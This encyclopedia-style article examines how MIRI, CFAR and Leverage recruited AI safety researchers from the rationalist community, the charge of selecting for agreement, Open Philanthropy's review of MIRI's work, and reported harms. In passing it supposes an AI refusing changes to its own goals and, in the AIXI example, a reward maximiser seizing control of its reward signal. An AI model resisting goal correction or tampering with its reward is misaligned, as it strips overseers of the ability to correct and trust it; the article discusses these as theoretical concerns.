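# Recruiting AI safety researchers from the rationalist community: insularity, selection for agreement, and the harms reported in 2021

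## How AI safety came to recruit from the rationalist community

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Companies, universities and governments now employ people to work on it, but in the 2000s almost no institutions supported it, and for about two decades much of its early talent came through one small community. Its members, who call themselves rationalists, gathered around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and around LessWrong, the website he founded. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some went to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation devoted to the problem, or at neighbouring organisations such as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Leverage Research. Critics say this route favoured people who already agreed with the founders over people with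 the right skills. In 2021 former staff of Leverage and MIRI published accounts of psychological harm, which others disputed.

The link between the rationalist community and AI safety was deliberate. Yudkowsky wrote about how to think partly because he wanted to find or train people who could work on AI.

### Friendly AI and the shortage of people

Yudkowsky called his goal Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are safe for humanity. Most researchers now call the work AI alignment. He worried about a machine that could improve its own design. Each improvement could make it better at the next, until it far surpassed people, and the goals it had by then would shape everything that followed. Getting those goals nearly right might not be enough. In one of his examples, minds that shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might build a civilisation that repeated a single peak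 experience for ever.

In a 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, MIRI's staff described the central theoretical question as how a program could keep rewriting its own code and still have "a constant overall goal" (Karnofsky, 2011). Informally, the answer looks easy. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone killed. A machine should refuse changes to its goals for the same reason.

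Yudkowsky could not turn that argument into a proof. A machine that accepts only rewrites it can prove safe has to trust the proofs of a successor at least as powerful as itself, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult. The theorem shows that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

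No profession trained people for such work, and Yudkowsky argued around 2010 that nobody could write a job advertisement for it. He looked instead for raw talent and speed of learning, for instance among medallists at the mathematics and programming olympiads. When a reader suggested recruiting from Google, Intel or the American defence research agency DARPA, he answered that this was not selective enough. Another reader, then a doctoral student, objected that olympiad contestants solve small, well-posed problems, while researchers have to guess which directions will be productive. This reader added that Google employed plenty of brilliant people.

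Money seemed to be a smaller obstacle than finding people. MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, was spending about $500,000 a year when its staff spoke to GiveWell. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, asked whether substantially more money would let them expand. They said they had no immediate plans for it, though they liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. They said a real attempt at Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the groundwork and the team. In the meantime, they counted "evangelism" among their main activities, meaning interesting more people in the work so that a team could form later.

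Yudkowsky kept to the same order in 2013, at a meeting with Karnofsky and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making body that grew out of GiveWell, records his strategy as gathering people able to map the theoretical problems and finding enough money to pay them.

The claim that people were scarcer than money is less certain than it sounds. In CFAR's early days, Yudkowsky said that he had tried less hard to find core researchers than to find funds. He suspected that with enough money he could identify the right people and talk to them, but he had never tried it. He also said that he knew of no good way to expand either the funding or the research team without rationalists. He had therefore judged researchers to be scarce without fully searching for them, and he meant the community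 he built to supply donors as well. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that the visiting fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations.

### Why the search began with essays on reasoning

Yudkowsky went from working on logic and self-modifying machines to blogging about cognitive bias because he thought most people could not weigh the case for Friendly AI without preparation. He liked to cite an experiment in which three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People picture one oily bird and ignore the number. He argued that unless people learn to correct for this habit, they will undervalue work on a danger to humanity's whole future.

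He also considered the subject unusually easy to get wrong, because people make mistakes when they think about AI, morality or extremely powerful agents, and Friendly AI involves all three. One mistake could spoil a long chain of argument, so he wrote many essays on common errors before making the argument itself.

In the essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky described a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong. He argued that many causes benefit when people reason better, because seeing their merits takes a little more rationality than usual. MIRI was the extreme case. After "years of bogging down", he wrote, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he had stepped back from the AI problem to produce people who could help with it. He did not expect all of them to join his own project, and he accepted this because he thought nobody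 can capture all the value they create and trying to do so can have bad side effects.

By 2011 he believed the plan was working, because MIRI had grown faster and drawn more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, agreed. He said the institute's writing on AI had brought in useful people, but not enough of them, and that the essays on reasoning did better. Both men were judging their own recruitment drive, and they observed its reach. A rising number of recruits doesn't show whether they were the best people available for the research.

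### The network, 2000 to 2021

Yudkowsky first published many of the essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He grouped them by theme into series to be read in order, which is why readers call them the Sequences. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he then used them as the initial content for LessWrong.

For its first few weeks, LessWrong banned discussion of AI. At least one post was exempt, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, in which the Singularity Institute asked for people with rationality, general competence and unusual skill in some area. Readers could use LessWrong without any interest in AI, but the institute was looking for help among them almost from the beginning.

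The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* credits *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Yudkowsky's Harry applies scientific method to magic, with leading people to LessWrong. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that fiction interested him because it conveys experience, while nonfiction conveys knowledge. He said a story can therefore let readers feel what it is like to reason in a certain way.

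CFAR taught reasoning at in-person workshops. In the 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Yudkowsky said that MIRI was trying to hand over as much of the "community growth stuff" to CFAR as possible. CFAR declared AI safety its focus some years later.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, took shape in the same years. It drew on overlapping crowds that included futurists, Silicon Valley technologists and rationalists, according to the journalist Lydia Laurenson in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*. Leverage was part of this scene. Its founder, the philosopher Geoff Anders, held that the main obstacle to solving the world's problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Staff could work on AI, ageing, factory farming or the decline of modern society. Leverage still shared backers with MIRI. Anders raised his first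 $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave to MIRI, and then hundreds of thousands more from Thiel.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, the future MIRI |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens, and Yudkowsky begins the Sequences |
| March 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| June 2009 | The Singularity Institute begins taking visiting fellows |
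| 2010 | Yudkowsky starts publishing the Harry Potter story, which he finishes in 2015 |
| 2011 | Anders founds Leverage Research |
| 2012 | CFAR opens |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; Leverage hosts an early effective altruism conference in its Oakland house |
| 2016 | CFAR announces a focus on AI safety |
| 2019 | Anders restructures Leverage, and almost all its employees leave |
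| 2021 | Zoe Curzi, formerly of Leverage, and Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, publish their accounts |

### Nevin Freeman's path

Nevin Freeman spent his early career at several of these organisations. He described that period to Laurenson, whose article was professionally fact-checked. She discloses that one of her main sources, another former employee, is a close friend of hers.

Freeman was taking a master's degree in transportation engineering because he wanted to do something about climate change. An article on treehugger.com, an environmental website, led him to LessWrong, which led him to a visiting fellowship at MIRI. According to the notice *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), volunteers came for anything from a week to three months to "learn, teach, and collaborate", and the institute paid for their flights, room and board.

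After the fellowship, Freeman took a job at a startup and began giving half his salary to support people working on AI. When he met Anders, he redirected the money to him, and soon joined Leverage as its fifth employee.

The first half of this story fits Yudkowsky's theory of recruitment well. Freeman arrived with a different cause, spent time among people who reasoned about causes in general, and ended up funding work on AI. The second half fits the caveat in the essay on common causes, since Freeman and his money both went to somebody else's project. He was a donor before he was an employee, which shows how little the network separated the two roles. He says that early Leverage "self-selected for people who didn't place their faith in existing institutions". People with that outlook have less reason to seek a second opinion from a university department or an established employer.

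Eli Rose, who worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, helped run a survey that asked people in and around effective altruism what had drawn them in. Personal contact was the most common answer. LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* accounted for a somewhat larger share than they did in a 2020 general survey of effective altruists. Rose's sample was about a tenth the size of that one, and the team had chosen people it thought likely to have come under such influences fairly recently. The answers support the idea that LessWrong and the story drew people into the field, but that personal contact mattered more than either.

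### Two charges that need separate evidence

Critics make two complaints about this route, often without separating them. The first is that recruiting from the readers of one author's essays selected the wrong people for the research. The second is that the organisations, or the social life around them, harmed some of the people who came.

Whether this recruitment selected good researchers and whether it harmed them are separate questions, since a laboratory can hire superb scientists and ruin their health. To judge selection, one would have to compare what these recruits achieved with what others, such as recruits from university computer science departments, would have achieved with the same money and time. Nobody can run that comparison now. To judge harm, one has to establish what happened, whether the organisation caused it, and how often such things happen among comparable people elsewhere.

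Arguments about one complaint are therefore poor arguments about the other. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about the dangers of AI. That is evidence of the community's good judgement, but it doesn't answer someone who reports mistreatment. Likewise, a researcher's breakdown is not evidence that their theorems are wrong.

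Doubts about selection predated the harms reported in 2021. In 2011, Karnofsky accepted much of MIRI's case that AI was dangerous, but he was "a pretty long way from sold" on its team and approach. Two years later, he asked whether its strategy targeted the right group of people, and Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

The most serious form of the complaint is that the field selected for agreement, meaning that it chose recruits, on purpose or in effect, because they already shared the group's beliefs. Some of this is harmless, since a group that studies a danger will mostly attract people who think the danger is real. It becomes a fault when the group treats belief as a substitute for ability, or screens out the people best placed to notice its mistakes. Yudkowsky's essays made harmless and harmful selection hard to tell apart, because they taught general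 reasoning and also argued for particular conclusions. He once wrote that an intelligent person who read LessWrong from start to finish should be able to dismiss the existing projects to build general AI. If a reader did dismiss them, that opinion alone would not show whether the essays had trained the reader well or had filtered for people inclined to agree with Yudkowsky.

Insularity often occurs together with selection for agreement, but either can exist without the other. Insularity means relying on a small closed circle for colleagues, friends, information and judgement of one's work. Karnofsky addressed the last of these in 2011, when he urged MIRI's staff to seek achievements that outsiders would recognise, so as to answer to "something other than your own intuitions". They replied that they were already trying to publish in academic journals. Insularity could also make harm worse,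 since a person whose friends are all colleagues has nobody outside the circle to ask whether an arrangement is normal.

A high-demand group asks its members for an unusual commitment of time, belief and private life, whether or not that commitment does any damage. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed people from several such groups, includes Benton House among them. It was a shared house meant to recruit talented young rationalists, and former residents remembered learning to drive, writing for LessWrong and getting a first programming job. Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional" but thinks that perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs formed within it, and that some of them did serious harm.

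The word "cult" blurs these distinctions. It implies a controlling leader and deceived followers, and using it prejudges the group. People with experience of Leverage told Brennan that no single wrongdoer was responsible for what went wrong there. If they are right, an investigator who relied on the usual picture of a cult would look for the wrong thing. People also disagree about what counts as a cult, so Brennan prefers to call the troubled groups "dysfunctional", although the article's title uses "cult". "Dysfunctional" is also a judgment, but "high-demand" at least refers to things an outsider can check, such as the hours a group asked for, who controlled the housing, and whether members kept any friends outside.

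## MIRI's hiring and the charge of selecting for agreement

From 2009 to about 2020, MIRI mostly hired people whose work its staff had already seen. A typical recruit read the institute's writing online, got to know someone who worked there, came to a workshop and did some trial work before receiving an offer. Critics object that anyone who completed this process was likely to agree with MIRI by the end, whatever their talent.

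### From visiting fellows to trial work

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a house in Santa Clara to work on the institute's projects. Later that year, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) opened the programme to newcomers all year round. Salamon, who worked at the institute, wanted people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Legal training, management experience and academic publications were bonuses, as was "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that would help someone notice what the institute was missing.

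These criteria select for concern about the danger, but not openly for agreement on how to address it. A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks at the programme told readers that they did not have to share the institute's particular beliefs, and that the staff would discuss any disagreement thoroughly. But Salamon was writing on LessWrong, whose readers were a narrower group than the people who could have met the criteria. Salamon also knew of brilliant people who had never applied because they doubted they were good enough, and several readers said that Yudkowsky's old description of the programmers he needed had discouraged them.

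The institute paid its fellows no stipend at first. By early 2011 some received $1,500 a month in addition to room and board, according to notes from Karnofsky's interview with the staff. Few established researchers with families could have accepted those terms.

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and workshops became its main way of finding researchers. MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares and explained why. Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Soares, who later became executive director, had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December 2013 workshop, where he showed that he could contribute. For the next few years, candidates usually had to attend a workshop before MIRI hired them. MIRI paid for travel, including international flights, and people who did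 well could work as contractors before either side committed to a full-time job.

Candidates worked on real problems in front of their future colleagues, which is a demanding test of ability. But MIRI chose the problems and judged the answers, so a gifted person who thought they were the wrong problems had little chance to show that ability.

By 2018 MIRI also wanted programmers, for research it had begun the year before. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) invited people "who natively think in math or code" and take the alignment problem seriously. They needed the skill of a high-end Google programmer, but not a doctorate, a machine learning background or research experience. Around 2010 Yudkowsky had dismissed Google as not selective enough to recruit from, so MIRI had widened its search.

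MIRI recruited through several programmes. Its summer programmes took six interns and thirty fellows in 2018. MIRI and CFAR also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a four-and-a-half-day workshop for people the recruiter thought likely to meet MIRI's technical standard. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes a $150,000 grant for stipends so that "aligned individuals" could leave their jobs and retrain. "Aligned" could mean either worried about AI or in agreement with MIRI.

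In the same update, MIRI warned that many people find its outlook weird, silly or wrong when they first meet it. Some come to agree over months or years as they gradually absorb the worldview. MIRI suggested that such people start with the Sequences in book form, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, CFAR workshops or time spent with people near MIRI. It acknowledged that converts might have been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Someone who read all this and still disagreed would have had little reason to apply, so this route could favour agreement even if interviewers never asked about beliefs.

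Buck Shlegeris, the programmer who did MIRI's recruiting, predicted in November 2018 that it would hire about ten engineers over the next year, but it hired about five. He had decided to raise the technical standard for hiring because small differences in competence seemed to make large differences in output. The engineers used difficult features of the programming language Haskell, and with few managers they had to decide for themselves what to work on. He had also come to prefer internships or trials before a full-time offer, and to put more weight on "culture fit", giving as an example the ability to do well in a self-directed environment. None of these criteria tests belief, but engineers who choose their own tasks have to understand the purpose of the research, and someone who doubts that purpose will probably choose badly by their employer's standards.

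### Two applicants

Viktoriya's *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* is one of the fullest public accounts of applying to MIRI. She was a machine-learning programmer living in Russia when she applied for an engineering job on 26 February 2020. Triplebyte, which screened programmers for MIRI, told her she had done particularly well on its quiz. Buck Shlegeris turned her down the same day but sent a list of tasks that might change his mind, each about a week's work. She chose eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to her earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), he told her that she had impressed him and that he would get back to her about the next steps.

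Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted MIRI's application process and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when hiring resumed. When she asked about it on LessWrong in 2021, he gave her general advice on finding a job in AI safety, but nobody reopened her application. She found work in Germany and later entered a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Viktoriya suspected that the pandemic was mostly an excuse. MIRI had hired at least three other people in the meantime, and she guessed that it no longer wanted programmers. A former staff member replied that MIRI tracked its applications, but that nobody checked whether any were being overlooked. Candidates whom the staff did not know how to judge often waited a long time or never heard back. The former staff member also thought Shlegeris had been better than they were at communicating with applicants.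 Another reader attributed the episode to the ordinary disorder of a small organisation. MIRI reported in December 2020 that it was turning away from the research for which it had wanted programmers, so Viktoriya may have been right that it no longer needed them, but that does not show that anyone misled her.

Her case is poor evidence of selection for agreement, because MIRI lost her even though she shared its priorities. She had passed up other American employers because they did not work on alignment.

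*AIRCS Workshop*, written by a MIRI applicant, describes a better test of the charge. The applicant had been a postdoctoral researcher and described himself as only adjacent to effective altruism. He took an easy quiz, had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, and did a paid fourteen-hour programming exercise. He then attended an AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, and MIRI turned him down half a week later. The recruiter replied publicly that the applicant was smart but not very involved with the AI safety community. The recruiter had guessed before the workshop that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to fit in right away, and felt that the workshop had confirmed it.

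In those years, people learned AI safety largely inside the rationalist community, through its websites, workshops and friendships. An employer may reasonably want someone who knows the subject, but testing for that knowledge also selected, to some degree, for members of the community.

### Karnofsky's charge and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to donors. He mostly criticized the institute's theory. He thought that even an AI with a carefully proved "Friendly" goal would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them as they develop. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, in which an advanced AI would remain a tool that recommends actions rather than an agent that carries them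 out. Google Maps, for example, shows the driver the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. He was also more than 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky saw little evidence that people at the institute reasoned better than others, as they believed they did. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play. He argued that such overconfidence leads a group to blame its critics' poor reasoning when it fails to persuade them. He believed it had also made the institute "too selective (in terms of looking for people who share its preconceptions)", both in hiring and in choosing whose feedback to take seriously. He made this charge in one sentence of a very long post and gave no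 example of a candidate the institute had rejected for disagreeing.

He wanted outside proof of ability, such as a commercially successful invention, as he had urged in 2011. The staff had doubted then that commercial inventions were wise, because spreading general knowledge about how to build AI might work against their mission. When he suggested keeping to harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, they still broadly disagreed, though they said they might change their minds. Their caution was principled, but it meant avoiding one of the tests that might have shown whether the institute was choosing people well.

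In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, agreed that its arguments were often vague and that its leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running it. He also accepted Karnofsky's complaint about the 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and said that the institute had since won judgments for repayment and tightened its controls. He conceded less about his colleagues' reasoning ability. He thought they were more rational than most people, though they had often overestimated themselves, and he pointed out that rationality only weakly predicts worldly success.

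Muehlhauser quoted the sentence about hiring but did not answer it directly. His closest reply was that the institute had to build a movement before it could find the money and people for a serious research team, which was why it had spent so much effort on LessWrong and so little on research.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools by arguing that a planning tool and an agent would pose similar internal problems, since both must model the world and the people in it. In either case, he argued, someone has to work out from the mathematics of a design what it would do in reality. His example was AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly general learner that tries to maximise its reward. A person with the right skill can tell from its equations that such a machine would try to seize control of its own reward signal. In the discussion below Muehlhauser's reply, Yudkowsky said he had never claimed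 to be good at managing people, and suggested that anyone unconvinced by his record of finding good mathematical problems should probably fund CFAR. Karnofsky countered that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its team ought to be.

### What a belief filter does to a pool of candidates

Karnofsky's sentence condenses an argument with several steps, the first of which is that filtering candidates by belief shrinks the pool. Suppose 10,000 people could do a certain kind of research, their skill is normally distributed, and an employer who can measure skill perfectly hires the best ten. Those ten will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose the employer first keeps only the 300 who share its beliefs, and that belief is unrelated to skill. The best ten of the 300 will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

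That is a large loss, since roughly one person in 3,000 is at least 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while about one in 70 is at least 2.2 above it. Each of the original top ten has a 3% chance of being among the 300, so the filter removes all ten nearly three times out of four.

The result depends on whom the employer could have hired without the filter. If the other 9,700 would not have taken the job, the employer has 300 candidates either way, and there is no loss. If 1,000 people would have taken it, including the 300, the loss is less than half a standard deviation.

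| People willing to take the job | Average skill of the best ten, no filter | Average skill of the best ten, believers only |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 300 (the believers) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Believers might also be better at the work on average. If so, and if their abilities are equally spread out, their best ten would be better by the same amount. To make up for the smaller pool, believers would need an average advantage of about 1.2 standard deviations if all 10,000 were willing, but only about 0.4 if 1,000 were.

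Selecting for agreement also makes colleagues worse at catching each other's mistakes. If five researchers each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, all five will miss it half the time, and five readers are no better than one. Outsiders willing to join might have been worth hiring for this reason alone, even if they were slightly less able. Salamon's bonus for "cognitive diversity" shows that the institute had seen the problem by 2009.

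Hiring people for their beliefs also rewards deference, because candidates learn what to say. Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, later wrote that putting up little resistance to the organisation's narratives helped people get hired. People hired on those terms have a reason to keep agreeing, and their agreement becomes weaker and weaker evidence that the founders are right.

### Conviction as a qualification

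MIRI's defenders can accept all of this arithmetic and argue that MIRI was actually near the bottom row of the table. In 2011 Salamon earned about $36,000 a year and Yudkowsky $80,000. Muehlhauser needed people clever enough for the research who would accept a charity's salary and give up the advancement a university could offer, to work on a subject that looked like science fiction to outsiders. In 2018 MIRI was still telling applicants that the job would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job. Most people who thought the danger imaginary would have turned it down anyway, so selecting for agreement would have excluded few people MIRI could have hired.

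Conviction might also have made people better at the work. The field had no textbooks, few supervisors and no agreed list of problems, so a researcher who did not believe in the danger could easily have drifted towards a neighbouring question that a journal would publish. Yudkowsky's AIXI example also suggests that seeing why a design is dangerous is part of the skill. The believers had recognised an important problem early. MIRI was writing in depth about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals by 2001, when few others paid attention, and Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers later agreed that it deserved some funding in recognition of that work. For an employer in 2005, a candidate's concern about AI would have been a useful sign of good judgement.

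This defence justifies selecting for the belief that the danger is real, but it gives much less support to selecting for the belief that MIRI had the right way to deal with it. As the field grew, plenty of capable people came to take the problem seriously without sharing MIRI's approach, and by 2018 MIRI itself was recommending three other teams to job-seekers, at Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Selecting for agreement with MIRI's approach had excluded almost no capable candidates in 2005, but by 2018 it could exclude many.

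### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Some of those people took part in the most thorough outside examination of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months, all from a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of how sure to be of a mathematical statement that would take too long to prove, and the fifth was about how a program can reliably reason about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy asked for the selection to favour newer staff because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. The review is therefore the closest thing available to an outside test of MIRI's recruiting.

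Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four results MIRI had written up, so that two advisers read each result in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, on what MIRI called logical induction, existed only as a presentation, which Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey attended and reviewed. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

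The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper stood out because relatively few computer scientists could have written it, and the reviewers disagreed about another. Overall, the advisers thought an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce similar results in one to three years. Most of them did not think that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. That warning looks stronger now, because the most capable AI systems have since come from deep learning.

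Before the review, MIRI predicted that the readers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. That could be a fair description of unfamiliar research, but it also resembles the habit Karnofsky had complained of in 2012, of attributing criticism to the critics' limits. Open Philanthropy took the difficulty seriously and admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge. Christiano had thought about these topics longest and was the most optimistic about them. Either he understood them best or long exposure had made him more sympathetic, and the review doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which.

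The comparison with a student is only indirect evidence about selection. The advisers believed that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive over the same period. If they were right, the reason may be that MIRI's recruits lacked experienced guidance, not that they were less able. Open Philanthropy worried about this kind of isolation. It noted MIRI's limited contact with universities and found that only one recent hire had much practical experience of machine learning.

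Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It gave the grant because it valued MIRI's early work on the problem, thought its own judgement might be mistaken, and wanted more people and more varied approaches in a neglected field. The time the senior staff had spent on the review was another reason to pay something. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date.

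Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains a larger grant made a year later, of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

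### The research record

Logical induction is the best evidence that MIRI's methods could find talent. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't give a useful probability that the billionth digit of pi is a 7. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should presumably say one in ten. MIRI's researchers designed an algorithm that treats such probabilities as prices in a market where simple computer programs bet on mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited loss. As the algorithm runs, its probabilities become sensible, often well before anyone has a proof.

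MIRI also lists reflective oracles among its contributions. Two reasoners trying to predict each other can fall into an endless loop, each modelling the other's model of itself. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a contradiction. In theory, this lets equally powerful agents reason about each other without paradox.

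These are real results by people MIRI recruited in an unusual way, but the results have not changed how companies build AI. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and said it had not intended them to, because its aim was to become less confused about how reasoning works. Outsiders can hardly measure how much confusion a theorem has removed, even if they can check that it is correct.

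From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into finding new foundations for AI that could replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to new experiments.

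Most attempts at very hard problems fail, and this project might have failed with any staff, so its failure does not prove that MIRI hired the wrong people. Because MIRI kept most of this research private, outsiders cannot examine where it went wrong or whether a sceptical colleague would have seen the trouble sooner. Soares's frankness is some evidence against the charge, since leaders surrounded by deferential staff find it easy to keep a failing project going. But MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen, and expected its next projects to look unlike the ones popular elsewhere. It did consider making room for a wider variety of approaches, with some exchange of ideas between them, which is roughly what a critic of selection for agreement would have recommended.

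In 2018 MIRI told prospective recruits that its work was research, not outreach. By 2024 it had reversed that priority, and Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) set out a turn towards policy and communication. One reader who welcomed the change was concerned that MIRI might have recruited many of its staff for their technical knowledge, general rationality and optimism about solving alignment, while persuading governments to slow AI down could require quite different skills.

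## CFAR's workshops as a route into AI safety

CFAR began by teaching reasoning, but by the end of the 2010s it was putting much of its effort into finding researchers and engineers for MIRI. Some former staff also say its leaders used its methods on employees who could not easily refuse.

### What happened at a workshop

CFAR taught its techniques in short classes, where participants tried them on their own problems. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question on which both their opinions depend. In goal factoring, someone who wants to go to medical school, for example, lists what they hope to get from it, looks for other ways to get each thing, and then makes a new plan. Some programmes added circling, a group conversation about what people are feeling and noticing in one another in the moment. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR and one of its leaders throughout, said the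 purpose of circling was to bring the subtext of a conversation into the open.

Someone who worked at CFAR full-time from 2014 to 2016 said that running these programmes took up most of the staff's time. Adam Scholl, who was working there by 2018, wrote that CFAR's training for workshop mentors included extensive advice on avoiding psychological harm, because such harm did sometimes happen. CFAR also discouraged staff from discussing psychedelic drugs with participants.

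*AIRCS Workshop*, an applicant's account, describes a programme called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. About twenty people spent five nights there in 2019, and MIRI paid for their travel and food. Small groups attended 70-minute sessions with 20-minute breaks. One speaker explained how he had tried and failed to simulate the nervous system of a tiny worm. Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, compared the computing power of modern machines with that of brains and of evolution, and asked the group what was wrong with the comparison. The programme also included two small circles and a long one for everybody. One participant asked why they were doing circles when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

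### From general reasoning to recruitment

CFAR worked with MIRI long before it announced a focus on AI. It ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which was meant to steer promising people towards MIRI, and its staff looked out for likely candidates at ordinary workshops. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, said this recruiting was a small part of CFAR's work in that period. A former colleague who writes as Unreal said CFAR's mission under executive director Pete Michaud was to find and train people who could respond to existential risk, especially from AI.

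CFAR made its focus on AI safety public in December 2016 with the post *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. The post argued that AI safety needed good collective thinking more than it needed people who said they supported it. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, alone and together, within the fairly small groups working on existential risk. The post named three audiences: people in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

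CFAR's slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", by which it meant that it would make people's judgement more accurate instead of spreading a message. The Brier score measures a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. As one reader pointed out, lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score means making forecasts less accurate.

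According to Sabien, some CFAR staff started AI Risk for Computer Scientists as a more or less independent project with logistical help from CFAR, and it grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it.

In October 2021 a LessWrong reader wrote that CFAR was now "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else", adding that this could be wrong. Salamon replied that it had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. MIRI had given up the research that CFAR had mostly been helping it recruit for. Sabien took her to mean that it had been true from roughly 2018 to 2020. Another reader thought "no longer true" was misleading, since CFAR had done hardly any public work for two years.

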